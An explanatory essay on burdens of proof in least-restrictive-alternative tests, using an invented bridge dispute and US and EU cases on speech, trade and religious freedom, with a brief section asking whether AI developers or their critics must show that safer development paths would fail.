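# Who must prove that safer alternatives would fail: least-restrictive-alternative tests and AI developers' claims of necessity

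## What a burden of proof decides, and what a necessity test asks

A least-restrictive-alternative test permits a harmful or restrictive measure only if nothing milder would achieve the same goal. Courts apply versions of it to laws that limit speech or trade, and writers on public-health ethics apply it to measures such as quarantine. The test compares an adopted measure with alternatives that may never have been tried, so the people who apply it often cannot tell whether a milder option would have worked. They then need a burden of proof, which is a rule that decides which side loses when that question can't be settled.

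In an invented case, a town bans all lorries from a stone bridge because cracks have opened in its arches. The ban forces local hauliers to take a 30-kilometre detour, so they propose a weight limit of 18 tonnes instead, which would let most of their fleet across. Engineers on both sides agree that lorries cause the cracking and that the ban will stop it. They cannot tell whether the damage comes from a few very heavy loads or from the constant passage of lorries of every size. The limit would protect the bridge as well as the ban does only if the heavy loads are the cause. Two years of strain measurements would probably settle the matter, but nobody has taken them.

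The hauliers go to a judge, who may uphold the ban only if it is necessary. Neither side can prove from the cracks and the engineers' reports whether the weight limit would work. The ban therefore falls if the town has to prove that the limit would fail, and stands if the hauliers have to prove that it would work.

### Who loses when nobody knows

"Burden of proof" covers two duties, which Justice O'Connor distinguished in her 2005 opinion for the US Supreme Court in *Schaffer v. Weast*. The burden of persuasion determines which side loses if the evidence leaves the question open. The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence to make an issue worth deciding.

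*Schaffer* was close to a controlled experiment on the burden of persuasion. The parents of a boy with learning disabilities thought the school district's plan for him was inadequate and wanted the district to pay for a private school. After a three-day hearing, an administrative judge called the evidence close, held that the parents bore the burden, and ruled for the district. A federal court then moved the burden to the district. The same administrative judge reconsidered the case, found the evidence in "equipoise" (evenly balanced), and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court put the burden back on the parents because they were the side that had asked for relief, and they lost.

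O'Connor also warned against making too much of this, since very few cases will end in an exact tie. Her point is fair for school hearings, where both sides can call experts and the child's records are available, but it is weaker for the bridge. New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?* takes a definition from *Black's Law Dictionary* that also covers questions on which there is no evidence, or whose answer is "simply too difficult to find". A dispute about an untried alternative can easily raise such a question, and then the burden alone may decide the outcome.

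How often the burden of proof decides a case depends on the standard of proof, which is set separately and determines how probable a claim must be before it counts as proved. The ordinary standard in American civil cases is the preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. "Clear and convincing" evidence is a more demanding standard, and criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that civil courts depart from the ordinary standard when a statute or the Constitution requires it, and in a few unusual cases of government coercion, such as taking away a person's citizenship. A trial court had ruled against a food distributor that claimed an exemption from overtime pay for its sales staff, because the company's proof was not clear and convincing. The Supreme Court lowered the standard to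 a preponderance and sent the case back, but the burden of proof stayed on the company.

The two choices interact, as the bridge example shows. Let *q* be the probability, on all the evidence, that the weight limit would fail to protect the bridge, and let *s* be the probability that the standard of proof requires. If the town bears the burden, it wins only when *q* is greater than *s*. If the hauliers bear it, they win only when 1 − *q* is greater than *s*, or equivalently when *q* is less than 1 − *s*. So whoever bears the burden loses when *q* lies between 1 − *s* and *s*.

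Under a preponderance standard *s* is 0.5, and that band shrinks to a single point, the exact tie that O'Connor thought rare. Courts seldom put a figure on "clear and convincing", but if it means 0.75, the band runs from 0.25 to 0.75. If the judge thinks it 60% likely that the weight limit would fail, the town wins under the ordinary standard whoever bears the burden. Under the stricter standard, whichever side bears the burden loses. So the stricter the standard, the more often the outcome depends on who bears the burden.

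The burden of production determines only whether there is enough evidence for an issue to be considered. Suppose the hauliers had told the judge only that there must be a gentler way to save the bridge. The town could hardly answer that, because it would have to refute every scheme anyone might think of, from speed limits to letting lorries cross one at a time. A judge can therefore require the hauliers to name an alternative and offer some support for it, perhaps a report on similar bridges that carry 18-tonne vehicles without harm. Under the New York Courts' definition, they need enough evidence to give a rational basis for a finding. Once they have produced it, the weight limit is a live issue, and the burden of persuasion (which may well lie on the town) decides who loses if the issue stays open. A rule can therefore consistently require challengers to name an alternative and then require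 the town to refute it.

A presumption is a rule that treats one fact as established once somebody has proved another, unless the opponent answers it. Imagine a local law under which an inspection certificate less than ten years old raises a presumption that a bridge is safe at the certified weight. The hauliers find a certificate for 18 tonnes, eight years old. What the town must now do varies by place, even within the United States:

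- Under the Idaho Supreme Court's *Idaho Rules of Evidence Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, the town would need only enough evidence for reasonable minds to conclude that the bridge is not safe at that weight. If it offered less, the judge would have to treat safety as proved. If it offered enough, the burden of persuasion would remain on whichever side had it before. Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 301. Presumptions in General in Civil Actions and Proceedings* is to the same effect.
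- Under the North Dakota rule, which the North Dakota Courts describe as stronger than its federal counterpart, the town would have to prove that the bridge is unsafe at 18 tonnes.

The fresh cracks would probably satisfy the Idaho rule, but they would not satisfy North Dakota's if the engineers remained undecided. People who invoke a "presumption" in favour of safety or liberty may mean that the other side must offer some evidence or that it must prove its case, so it is worth asking which they mean.

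None of these definitions settles where the burden should start, so that choice needs its own argument. In O'Connor's account, the usual default puts the burden on the party seeking relief. The reason, according to a treatise she quoted, is that this party generally wants to change the present state of affairs. In the bridge case, the default would put the burden on the hauliers, who brought the case, but the reason behind it would put the burden on the town, which changed the state of affairs when it closed a road that lorries had used for decades. Some rules instead put the burden on whoever claims an exception, which is why the food distributor in *E.M.D. Sales* had to prove that its staff fell outside the overtime law.

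### Three questions about one measure

So far the dispute has been about necessity, which is whether a milder measure would work as well. People often confuse this with effectiveness, which is whether the measure works at all, and with proportionality, which is whether the gain is worth the harm. European courts consider the three in sequence. ACA-Europe's *Proportionality*, a glossary entry from an association of administrative courts, lists them as suitability, necessity and "proportionality in the narrow sense". The third is called "narrow" because lawyers also use "proportionality" for the whole sequence.

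The ban can pass some of these tests and fail others, depending on the facts about the bridge. If the river is washing out the foundations and lorries have nothing to do with the cracks, the ban is ineffective, and there is little point in comparing it with a weight limit. If heavy loads alone do the damage, the ban is effective but unnecessary, because the 18-tonne limit would protect the bridge just as well and burden hauliers less. Suppose instead that lorries of every size do some damage, so only a total ban will stop the cracking. The ban is then effective and necessary for its purpose, but it is still not worth having if the cracks are cosmetic and the detour delays oxygen deliveries to a hospital.

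People are most often confused by a measure that does far more good than harm but is still unnecessary. Compared with leaving the bridge open to everything, the ban may be well worthwhile, because the town keeps its bridge and only a few firms pay more for diesel. But if the weight limit would also have kept the bridge standing, those firms have paid more for nothing. The two judgments use different baselines, meaning the state of affairs against which one compares a measure and its alternatives. A claim of net benefit usually takes doing nothing as its baseline, while a claim of necessity has to survive comparison with the other things the town could have done.

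The European Union's Court of Justice decided a real case much like this one in 2011 (the judgment is on BAILII, a free database of case law). To reduce nitrogen dioxide in the air, Austria had barred lorries of over 7.5 tonnes from a stretch of motorway in the Inn valley if they carried certain goods that could readily go by rail. The Court accepted that the ban was suitable, since nobody disputed that it cut emissions in the area by about 1.5% a year. Austria lost on necessity. The European Commission, which brought the case, had named two milder measures: a permanent speed limit of 100 km/h in place of a variable one, and an extension of an existing ban on the more polluting classes of lorry.

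Austria argued that a permanent speed limit would cut emissions by only 1.1% a year. The Court replied that this estimate rested on the speeds people actually drove, an average of 103 km/h under a 100 km/h limit, and that it was Austria's job to enforce the limit. As for the classes of lorry, Austria said that newer models often gave off more nitrogen dioxide than older ones, so it needed to study the matter further before widening the ban. This argument failed because Austria had to show that the alternatives were inadequate, and by asking for more study it conceded that it had not yet done so, even though the same request would sound like responsible caution in many settings. The Court had imposed the same duty in an earlier judgment against an Austrian lorry ban. *ECJ Trade and Environment* (2006), a commentary on that judgment, explains that this is because a state that invokes an exception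 to free trade bears the burden of proof.

### Strict scrutiny in outline

The best-known American test of this kind is strict scrutiny, which courts apply to laws that restrict speech because of its content or that target a particular religious faith. According to Middle Tennessee State University's *Strict Scrutiny*, the government must show a compelling interest, a very strong reason for the law. It must also show that the law is narrowly tailored to that interest or, in the stricter wording, that it is the least speech-restrictive means available. If the government fails on either point, the court strikes down the law.

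In 2025, the Supreme Court called strict scrutiny "the most demanding test known to constitutional law", in a passage that The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, highlighted as useful for challenging speech restrictions. The government bears the burden under this test, as the Court confirmed in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). How far such protection should extend to religious conduct remains contested. Ford (2026), in *Will the Supreme Court Forsake Antonin Scalia's Warning?*, describes the Court's conservative bloc as keen on a breadth of religious freedom that Justice Scalia thought would lead to "anarchy".

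Most laws never face strict scrutiny, and the milder tests change what must be proved as well as how hard it is to prove. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) explains that under intermediate scrutiny, the government must prove that a law is not substantially broader than necessary to serve an important interest. Under rational-basis review, the law need only be reasonably related to a legitimate interest. The Texas law in that report required pornographic websites to check their users' ages. The Court upheld it under intermediate scrutiny while accepting that filtering software might work equally well or better, which could have been enough to defeat the law under strict scrutiny. The hauliers would get little help from the stricter tests in an American court, because driving a lorry over a bridge is not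 protected speech or worship. A judge would most likely ask only whether the ban was a reasonable way to look after the bridge.

### The question for AI developers

An argument about artificial intelligence has a similar gap in its evidence. Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, often say that advanced AI will help to reduce grave dangers such as disease. Many of them also accept that it creates catastrophic risk, the possibility of harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control over events. Some go further and say that no less risky course would adequately reduce dangers such as disease, which amounts to a necessity claim. Someone then has to show whether a safer alternative exists, such as slower development or narrower systems built only for medical research. The parallel with the bridge is imperfect, because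 the town restricts what the hauliers may do, whereas an AI developer exposes other people to a danger, and a burden designed for governments may not suit a private company. But the uncertainty is much the same. Nobody has followed the safer course to its end, so identical evidence could lead to opposite answers depending on whether developers must prove that this course would fail or critics must prove that it would succeed.

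## Why the US government must prove that alternatives would fail

Under strict scrutiny, the government loses if it is unclear whether a less restrictive law would have worked. The Supreme Court's reasoning for this rule comes from a property tax case, and the Court later applied that reasoning in cases about cable television and the internet.

### The argument from unavoidable error

In 1954, California added an oath to the form on which veterans claimed a property-tax exemption. Applicants had to declare that they did not advocate violently overthrowing the government or supporting a foreign government in a war against the United States. Two World War II veterans crossed out the oath, and their local assessors refused them the exemption.

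California's highest court had read the rule narrowly, to deny the tax exemption only to people whose advocacy was already a crime. In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court assumed that a state could deny them the exemption and considered only who had to prove what. Under California's procedure, a veteran had to persuade the assessor, and later a judge, that he did not engage in criminal advocacy. An assessor who doubted a veteran's signed oath could still refuse the exemption. The tax authorities said that they were following their usual procedure, and the Court agreed that in most tax disputes it is fair to make the taxpayer prove his claim.

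Justice Brennan, writing for the Court, thought it unfair to put the burden of proof on the veterans. Courts sometimes get the facts wrong, he reasoned, and both sides have to accept that risk. But when one side has "an interest of transcending value" at stake, as a criminal defendant has in his liberty, the law can reduce the errors against that side by making the other side prove its case. Brennan considered free speech such an interest, so California had to prove that the veterans had engaged in criminal advocacy.

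Suppose the evidence about each of 100 veterans is evenly balanced, and 50 of them really are criminal advocates. If the veterans bear the burden of proof, all 100 lose the tax exemption, and the state wrongly penalises 50 of them. If the state bears it, all 100 keep the exemption, and 50 get tax relief they should not have. The court makes 50 mistakes either way, and the burden only determines which kind. Brennan thought California had no interest important enough to justify a procedure that was bound to suppress lawful speech.

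He also thought the harm would reach people who never went to court. A man who knows he will have to prove his words lawful will "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" than he would if the state had to prove them unlawful. It is also hard to see how anyone could prove he had never advocated something. Brennan allowed that a defendant may sometimes have to produce evidence, but only after the state has proved enough to make it fair to ask him for an explanation.

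*Speiser* was an easy case in two respects. A tax exemption matters little compared with political speech, and the disputed fact was what a person had already said. In a least-restrictive-alternative test, courts often weigh speech against a serious harm, and they must predict how an untried policy would work.

### A draw over cable television

Both difficulties arose in *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000, reproduced on the legal information site FindLaw). Cable companies scrambled sexually explicit channels so that only paying customers could watch them. Older scrambling equipment sometimes let pictures or sound through to other homes, a fault known as signal bleed. In 1996, Congress ordered cable companies either to block these channels completely or to show them only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m.

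Better scrambling was too expensive to install across whole systems, so most companies (69% in one survey) restricted the hours when they showed adult programmes. The programmes were therefore unavailable for two-thirds of the day, even to willing subscribers in homes without children. Households had previously watched 30 to 50% of their adult programmes before 10 p.m.

The same Act contained a milder measure, which required cable companies to block a channel completely, free of charge, for any subscriber who asked. This alternative had something like a trial between March 1996 and May 1997, when court orders kept the government from enforcing the restriction on hours and blocking on request was the only federal blocking rule in force. Fewer than 0.5% of cable subscribers asked for it. Justice Kennedy, who wrote for a majority of five, conceded that the public had greeted the measure with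 "a collective yawn".

That looks like good evidence that the alternative had failed. The trial court, however, saw three possible explanations for the figure:

- Blocking on request was not an effective remedy, because of technical or other limits.
- It could have been effective, but the cable companies had not told enough people about it.
- Signal bleed troubled far fewer households than the government had supposed.

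The law could have survived only if the free blocking did not work. If subscribers had not heard of the blocking, the government could publicise it, and if few had a problem, there was little reason to take the programmes off the air for 16 hours a day. The trial judges found that ineffective blocking and a minor problem were "equally consistent" with the evidence, and they could not tell whether subscribers had received enough notice. Kennedy called this at best a draw and wrote that "the tie goes to free expression".

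Justice O'Connor was one of the four dissenters, and five years later she wrote in *Schaffer* that exact ties are rare. One case cannot show how common ties are. But this tie arose after a full trial and more than a year's experience of the alternative, so a tie seems at least as likely when the alternative is untried.

The trial court gave the government two chances to break the tie. When the court asked for better evidence on the extent of signal bleed, the government submitted an expert's spreadsheet with an estimate that 39 million homes with 29.5 million children could be exposed, but nobody had surveyed how many of those homes actually were. Its only other evidence of the problem was a handful of complaints from the 16 years since Playboy began broadcasting, and in all but one the cable company had fixed the problem for free or offered to. The court also invited evidence on how well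 blocking on request would work if the companies promoted it, and the government produced nothing that settled the point.

The government's lawyers objected that the trial court was comparing the law with a "hypothetical, enhanced version" of blocking on request. The objection had some merit, because the judges had sketched a publicity campaign, with notices in monthly bills and advertisements on other channels, that nobody had run. Kennedy answered that the trial court did not have to predict how well such a campaign would work. Once the government faced a plausible alternative, it had to prove that the alternative would be ineffective. The lack of testing therefore counted against the government, though it was hardly to blame, since the judges had only just designed the campaign.

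The government also made two predictions that are hard to reconcile. It argued that many parents would do nothing, even if they knew about the free blocking. It also argued that so many households would order blocking devices that the cost would drive Playboy's channels off the air, making the alternative as restrictive as the law. Kennedy found no evidence for the second prediction and refused to presume the first. He added that the restriction on hours also left a gap, since signal bleed continued after 10 p.m., when teenagers might be watching alone. Nobody had measured whether restricting hours or blocking on request would leave more children exposed.

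Kennedy gave two reasons for making the government bear the burden. First, he repeated Brennan's point that only a fine line separates protected speech from speech that the state may punish. Second, he said that giving the government the benefit of the doubt could leave in place rules that silence dissent or try to shape people's personalities. Brennan's argument about error depends on which side has more to lose from a mistake, a comparison that can also be made between private parties. The concern about official censorship applies more narrowly, since it is no reason to put the burden on a private company that restricts nobody's speech.

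The rule can still lead to harm, despite both reasons for it. Kennedy accepted that some children would see signal bleed under a voluntary scheme, and that a graphic image could harm a young child. He did not try to weigh that harm against the lost hours of viewing. The First Amendment, which protects free speech, set the ranking of the two interests before anyone looked at the evidence.

### Filters, and a gap in the evidence

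The U.S. Supreme Court applied the same rule to the internet in *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004). Under the Child Online Protection Act of 1998, commercial publishers could be fined $50,000 and imprisoned for six months if they knowingly posted material that was "harmful to minors". They had a defence if they had checked their visitors' ages, for example by asking for a credit card. Web publishers and civil-liberties groups sued before anyone had been prosecuted. As a milder alternative, they proposed that the government encourage parents to install software that filters out such material.

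The trial court suspended the Act until it could hold a full trial, which took place years later. A party that asks for such a suspension normally has to show that it will probably win. Kennedy, again writing for five Justices, held that this rule did not move the burden back to the challengers. Because the government would bear the burden of persuasion at trial, the challengers counted as likely to win unless the government showed that filters were less effective than the Act.

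Kennedy thought filters clearly restrict speech less than the Act, because households can choose to use them, adults can switch them off, and they don't make publishing a crime. He also thought they might well protect children better. One witness had estimated that 40% of the harmful material came from abroad, where the Act could not reach it, and American publishers could move there too. Some minors could pass age checks with their own credit cards. Filters could also screen email, while the Act covered only the World Wide Web.

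Congress itself had set up a commission to compare the methods, and in 2000 the commission scored each of them for effectiveness:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Filters on an internet provider's servers | 7.4 |
| Filters on the user's own computer | 6.5 |
| Age checks by an independent service | 5.9 |
| Age checks by credit card | 5.5 |

These ratings were a panel's judgments, not measurements of how much material each method let through, and the gap between filters on a home computer and independent age checks is small. If the challengers had borne the burden of proof, the government could have relied heavily on these weaknesses in the evidence. But the government had to show that filters were worse, and the body Congress had appointed to study the matter had concluded that they were better.

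The government could still point out that filters block some harmless pages and miss some harmful ones. The trial court had noted that nobody offered figures on how often either happens. Kennedy acknowledged these flaws but said the government had to show that filters were less effective than the Act. The challengers did not have to offer evidence that filters were more effective. Requiring a comparison makes sense because the Act had gaps too, so listing the filters' flaws would not establish which method protects more children.

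Kennedy said the Act should be compared with the other effective measures available to the government. He counted a campaign to promote filters among them, since Congress could give schools and libraries strong incentives to use filters and could support their development. He rejected asking only whether the Act protected any children whom the filters already on sale missed, because almost any restriction adds something to what already exists and so would pass that test. Justice Breyer, in dissent, denied that filters were an alternative to the Act at all.

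The Court also worried about the age of the evidence. The trial court had made its findings in February 1999, more than five years before the Supreme Court ruled. In that time, the number of internet hosts (computers connected to the network) had grown from 36.7 million to 233.1 million, and filters had probably improved. Congress had also passed two more laws that might serve as less restrictive alternatives, one against misleading website names and one that created a "Dot Kids" domain for children under 13. The Court sent the case back so that both sides could update the evidence, and Kennedy wrote that the government might still prove its case.

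Meanwhile, the Act stayed suspended, and on this question Kennedy did compare the harm from two possible mistakes. Wrongly letting the Act take effect might lead publishers to censor themselves, because the age-check defence would help them only once they were on trial. Wrongly keeping it suspended would do little harm in the meantime, since there were no prosecutions to interrupt and prosecutors could still use the obscenity laws.

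The government failed to prove its case. After a full trial, the district court permanently barred enforcement of the Act in 2007, and an appeals court upheld that decision in 2008. In January 2009 the Supreme Court declined to take the case again, and the Act never came into force.

### Who has to show what

Together, the three cases divide the work between the two sides in this order:

1. The challengers show that the law burdens protected speech because of its content. The government did not dispute this in *Ashcroft*. *Speiser* limits what a court can demand here, because a state may not make speakers prove that their own words are lawful.
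2. The government shows that it has a compelling interest, such as the protection of children.
3. The challengers name a plausible alternative that restricts speech less.
4. The government proves that this alternative would be less effective. If the evidence leaves the question open, the law falls.

Because challengers must name an alternative, the government doesn't have to refute every conceivable one. But the challengers in *Ashcroft* only had to show that their proposal was plausible. The government then had the harder task of proving that it would fail. Tests in other areas of law divide these duties differently.

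It is somewhat unclear how light the duty is, because neither case involved a purely imaginary alternative. Blocking on request was already law when Playboy sued, and parents could already buy filters, but nobody had made a serious effort to promote them. Kennedy's opinions therefore give good support to challengers who propose to extend or publicise something that exists, but less to those who propose something nobody has built yet.

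### Where the rule stops

The government has to refute alternatives in this way only when strict scrutiny applies. The importance of that condition is plain from the history of the Texas age-check law, which the Court upheld in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025). The law covers commercial websites on which more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. They must check that visitors are adults, using official identification or records of transactions, or risk penalties of up to $10,000 a day. Three courts considered the law, and each applied a different test:

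| Court | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Federal trial court | Strict scrutiny | Texas lost. It had not shown that age checks were the least restrictive means, and the court thought that encouraging parents to install filters would restrict less. |
| Federal appeals court | Rational-basis review | Texas won, because age checks are rationally related to keeping minors away from pornography. |
| Supreme Court | Intermediate scrutiny | Texas won, because age checks serve an important interest and do not burden substantially more speech than necessary. |

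The trial court's argument about filters was the one that had succeeded in *Ashcroft*, but under intermediate scrutiny it no longer decided anything.

Justice Thomas, writing for six Justices, chose the milder test because minors have no right to see material that is obscene for them. A state may therefore keep it from them, and asking for proof of age is an ordinary way to do so. He considered any burden on adults incidental. According to the official summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion, another reason was that strict scrutiny is "almost always fatal in fact", so it would put even long-accepted age checks in shops at risk. On this account, the majority rejected strict scrutiny partly because it would have placed such a heavy burden on the government to defend a law that the majority considered traditional and legitimate.

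The decision is hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. Thomas distinguished *Playboy* and *Ashcroft* as cases about bans, whereas Texas only requires adults to prove their age. But Kennedy wrote in *Playboy* that the difference between burdening speech and banning it is a matter of degree, and that courts must apply the same scrutiny to both. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticised the majority for treating burdens and bans differently. The majority does have a reply, at least on *Ashcroft*, because the 1998 Act made publishing a crime and offered age checks only as a defence, so even a publisher that checked ages might have had to stand trial.

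Justice Kagan argued in dissent that strict scrutiny should apply to Texas's age-verification law because it impedes adults' access to protected speech on account of its content (Howe, 2025, *Court allows Texas’ law on age-verification for pornography sites*). But she also wrote that the law "might well pass" strict scrutiny, and that Texas might be right to say it had no less restrictive option (Virginia Lawyers Weekly, 2025, *Justices*). She disagreed with the majority about whether Texas should have to prove it had none.

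Nine months later, another case about protecting minors had the opposite result. In 2019, Colorado had barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity (conversion therapy). The state cited growing evidence associating the practice with depression and suicide attempts. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who treats clients only by talking with them, asked the courts to stop Colorado from applying the ban to her. The lower courts refused because they regarded the ban as a rule about professional conduct, so Colorado had to show only a rational link to a legitimate goal.

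In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), eight U.S. Supreme Court Justices held that the lower courts had not reviewed Colorado's conversion therapy ban rigorously enough. The ban allowed Chiles to support a client's exploration of identity but not to help a client who wanted to change, so it regulated which views she could express. The Court did not compare the ban with any alternative. It sent the case back for proceedings "consistent with this opinion", which Reason's *Why SCOTUS Ruled 8–1 Against Colorado's 'Conversion Therapy' Ban* (2026) reads as an order to review the ban again under strict scrutiny.

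On that reading, if Chiles named malpractice suits as a milder way to protect minors, Colorado would have to prove that such suits would protect them less well than the ban does. Justice Gorsuch's majority opinion contrasted the two, though it did not offer malpractice suits as an alternative. A client who sues for malpractice must prove an injury and that the counsellor's breach of duty caused it. Gorsuch noted that such exacting requirements can leave speech some "breathing room". Brennan had made much the same point about California's veterans.

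The Justices disagreed about how far this protection should reach. Justice Kagan joined the majority but wrote that a law restricting what counsellors may discuss, without favouring one view, would raise a harder question. Justice Jackson, the only dissenter, would not have applied heightened scrutiny because she saw the ban as a regulation of medical treatment. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Chiles v. Salazar* makes a related criticism on public health grounds, arguing that the First Amendment had never before subjected a state's power to protect children from a harmful therapy to strict scrutiny.

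## Which alternatives must be ruled out, and how thoroughly

A government that has to refute milder alternatives can never be sure it has finished, because someone can always think of another. Justice Blackmun raised this worry in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Illinois State Board of Elections v. Socialist Workers Party* (1979). Illinois required new parties and independent candidates to collect 25,000 signatures to get on the statewide ballot. For local offices, it required signatures equal to 5% of the people who had voted in the previous election, which in Chicago came to far more than 25,000. The Court held that the state could not require more signatures in one city than in the whole of Illinois. Blackmun's worry made no difference to the result, because the state already used a milder rule for statewide offices and the election board gave no reason why Chicago needed a stricter one.

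Blackmun joined the decision but distrusted the requirement that states use the "least drastic means". He wrote that any judge with some imagination could find something "a little less 'drastic' or a little less 'restrictive' in almost any situation", and so have grounds to strike the law down. Justice Breyer quoted the remark 25 years later in his dissent in *Ashcroft*, the U.S. Supreme Court case about internet filters. He added that judges who imagine alternatives, unlike legislators, do not have to fund them. There must be some limit to what the government has to refute, or no law would survive the test.

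### Which alternatives count

The fullest discussion of that limit comes from a case about eagle feathers. Federal law makes it a crime to possess them, but members of federally recognised tribes can get permits for religious use and apply for feathers from a national repository of dead eagles. Samuel Wilgus, who practised a Native American religion but did not belong to a tribe, was convicted of possessing feathers he had received as gifts. He relied on the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993, under which a federal law that substantially burdens religious practice must be the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest.

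In *United States v. Wilgus* (2011), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed that the least-restrictive-alternative requirement, read literally, obliges the government to prove that nobody could ever devise a milder rule. The court considered that impossible, so it required the government to support its own rule with evidence and refute the alternatives that the challenger proposes. Judges may consider only alternatives that the parties have put forward and the evidence supports, not ones they think of themselves.

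Wilgus suggested an amnesty for people who handed in illegally held feathers. The court thought the idea might be good but set it aside because nobody had offered evidence that it would work. It thus demanded more of challengers than the Supreme Court had in *Playboy*, where the government had to prove that a publicity campaign would fail even though nobody had run one. The two cases may be consistent, because the campaign would have promoted an existing blocking service, while the amnesty had only been proposed in a brief.

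The Tenth Circuit did not fully follow its own rule. The alternative it examined most closely came from the trial judge, who had proposed opening the permits to every sincere follower of a Native American religion. Nobody knew how many people would then apply. A sociologist had estimated the number for the government from census and survey data, but the trial judge found the estimate unconvincing. He ruled against the government but admitted that the result would be an "experiment" with unforeseeable risks.

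The appeals court reversed him without settling the number. In 2004, the repository received 1,822 requests and 1,647 eagles, and the wait for a whole golden eagle was at least three and a half years. Because there was no large untapped supply of dead birds, any new applicant would lengthen the queue for tribal members, and at least three men (Wilgus and two former co-defendants) were sure to apply. The government could prove that the alternative would serve the tribes less well, but not by how much.

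The same judges declined to find that wider permits would endanger the eagles. Longer queues might drive some tribal members to the black market, but legal permits might draw other buyers away from it. Without figures, the court couldn't tell which group would be larger, and it did not resolve that doubt in the government's favor. The government won because it had a second interest, protecting the tribes' culture, where the evidence consistently supported its case.

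The government also won because of how the court described that interest. The judges defined it as protecting the culture of federally recognised tribes, so every feather that went to Wilgus counted as a loss. Had they defined it as protecting Native American religion in general, a feather that Wilgus used in worship might have served the goal as well as any other. They had legal reasons for the narrower definition, including the wording of the statute and the government's historic duties to the tribes. But that definition largely settled the question that the comparison of alternatives was supposed to answer. If the restricting party can define its goal as narrowly as it likes, it can choose a definition that only its own measure will satisfy.

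A challenger who points to a rule that already works elsewhere avoids much of the difficulty of arguing from imagined alternatives. Gregory Holt, a Muslim prisoner in Arkansas, wanted to grow a half-inch beard for religious reasons. The prison forbade it, arguing that he could hide contraband in the beard or shave it off to disguise himself. A 2000 law gives prisoners much the same protection as the 1993 Act, and in *Holt v. Hobbs* the U.S. Supreme Court (2015) ruled for him unanimously. It doubted that anyone could hide much in half an inch of hair, especially since the prison had no similar limit on head hair. It also said the prison could guard against disguises by photographing prisoners with and without their beards.

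In a passage quoted by the law blog Appellate Law NJ, Justice Alito faulted Arkansas for not showing why it could not permit such beards when nearly all the other states and the federal government could. He called the practice elsewhere "not necessarily controlling", so Arkansas was free to show that its prisons were different. Arkansas argued that its prisoners lived in barracks and worked in fields, where a man who had just shaved off his beard might pass for somebody else. The Court replied that a prisoner could also change his appearance by shaving off his hair or moustache, both of which the prison let him grow.

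Explaining a difference is much easier than proving that no alternative exists. A rule already in force also has a record of what it costs and how often it fails. However, the method clearly favours alternatives that somebody has already adopted. If every jurisdiction has taken the same restrictive approach, there is nothing to compare, but that is not evidence that a milder approach would fail.

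### What the measure is compared with

Breyer said in *Ashcroft* that filters were part of the status quo rather than an alternative, because parents could already buy them when Congress passed the age-check law. Doing nothing is always less restrictive than doing something, he argued, so the fact that existing filters restrict less than a new law doesn't show whether the law is needed. He thought the Court should ask whether children were still seeing pornography despite the filters, and whether age checks would help.

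He answered yes to both questions. Filters cost about $40 per family and worked by looking for words, so they missed pictures without telltale text and blocked harmless pages, including some about the Quakers. They also did nothing for a child at a friend's house that had no filter. He thought that even if the law could not reach foreign sites, age checks would still make a difference to the other 60% of the material.

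Justice Kennedy, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, answered that almost any restriction would pass a test that starts from the status quo, and that a campaign to promote filters would go beyond the status quo.

Suppose that filters, as families use them now, protect 40 of every 100 children, and that a law adding age checks would raise the number to 60. The law is unnecessary if a campaign to promote filters would protect 70 without any new crime, but necessary if the campaign would protect only 50. The gain from 40 to 60 is the same either way, so it shows that the law is effective compared with the status quo, but not whether it is necessary.

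Breyer said that a court must weigh a law's burdens and the genuine alternatives as well as its gain, so it is unfair to complain that he would approve any restriction. He was also right that choosing between doing nothing and passing the law means comparing 40 with 60, and that the law does better. Kennedy's position therefore depended on the government's campaign to promote filters, about which the Court knew very little. The congressional commission had scored filters above age checks for effectiveness, but that score did not measure how many more families the government could persuade to use them.

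Kennedy's view is the stronger one on combinations. Age checks and a campaign together might protect 80 of every 100 children, compared with 70 for the campaign alone. If the government could compare the combination with the milder measure, the milder measure would nearly always lose, however well it worked, as long as the restriction added some protection. A necessity test has to exclude that comparison, because otherwise it would rule out very few restrictions. In this example, excluding it leaves ten more children in every 100 unprotected, and *Ashcroft* provides no way to decide when such a loss is too great.

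Later decisions have used different baselines. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. The Court's baseline was the existing age-rating scheme, which the industry ran and shops enforced voluntarily. About 20% of those under 17 could still buy games rated unsuitable for them, but the Court said that the state had no compelling interest in each further percentage point of progress. A status-quo baseline can therefore count against the government if existing measures have dealt with most of the problem.

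In *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), Florida had barred judicial candidates from personally asking for campaign money. A candidate who had signed a fundraising letter argued that limits on contribution size would be enough. Florida already had such limits, and the Court held that adopting one measure did not prevent the state from adding another. Kennedy had rejected similar reasoning in *Ashcroft*, but in *Williams-Yulee* the Court also gave reasons to think that the existing limits missed part of the problem.

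### How effective and how affordable an alternative must be

In *Ashcroft*, the U.S. Supreme Court said, quoting a 1997 case, that a speech restriction is unacceptable if less restrictive alternatives would be "at least as effective". Breyer thought this test would reject too many restrictions if there were no limit on what the government could spend on alternatives. The government could give every family a free computer with a filter installed, hire federal staff to train parents, and spend millions on better software. Filters might then work extremely well. But he wrote that the Constitution cannot require the government to disprove "magic solutions", meaning proposals so general that they would solve any problem.

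The objection is strong against an alternative such as "better software", whose description assumes that it works. It is weaker against giving schools and libraries incentives to use existing filters, one of the alternatives Kennedy had in mind. The majority did not ask challengers for details, but a sensible challenger would say roughly what the alternative consists of and what it would cost, so that the government has something definite to refute.

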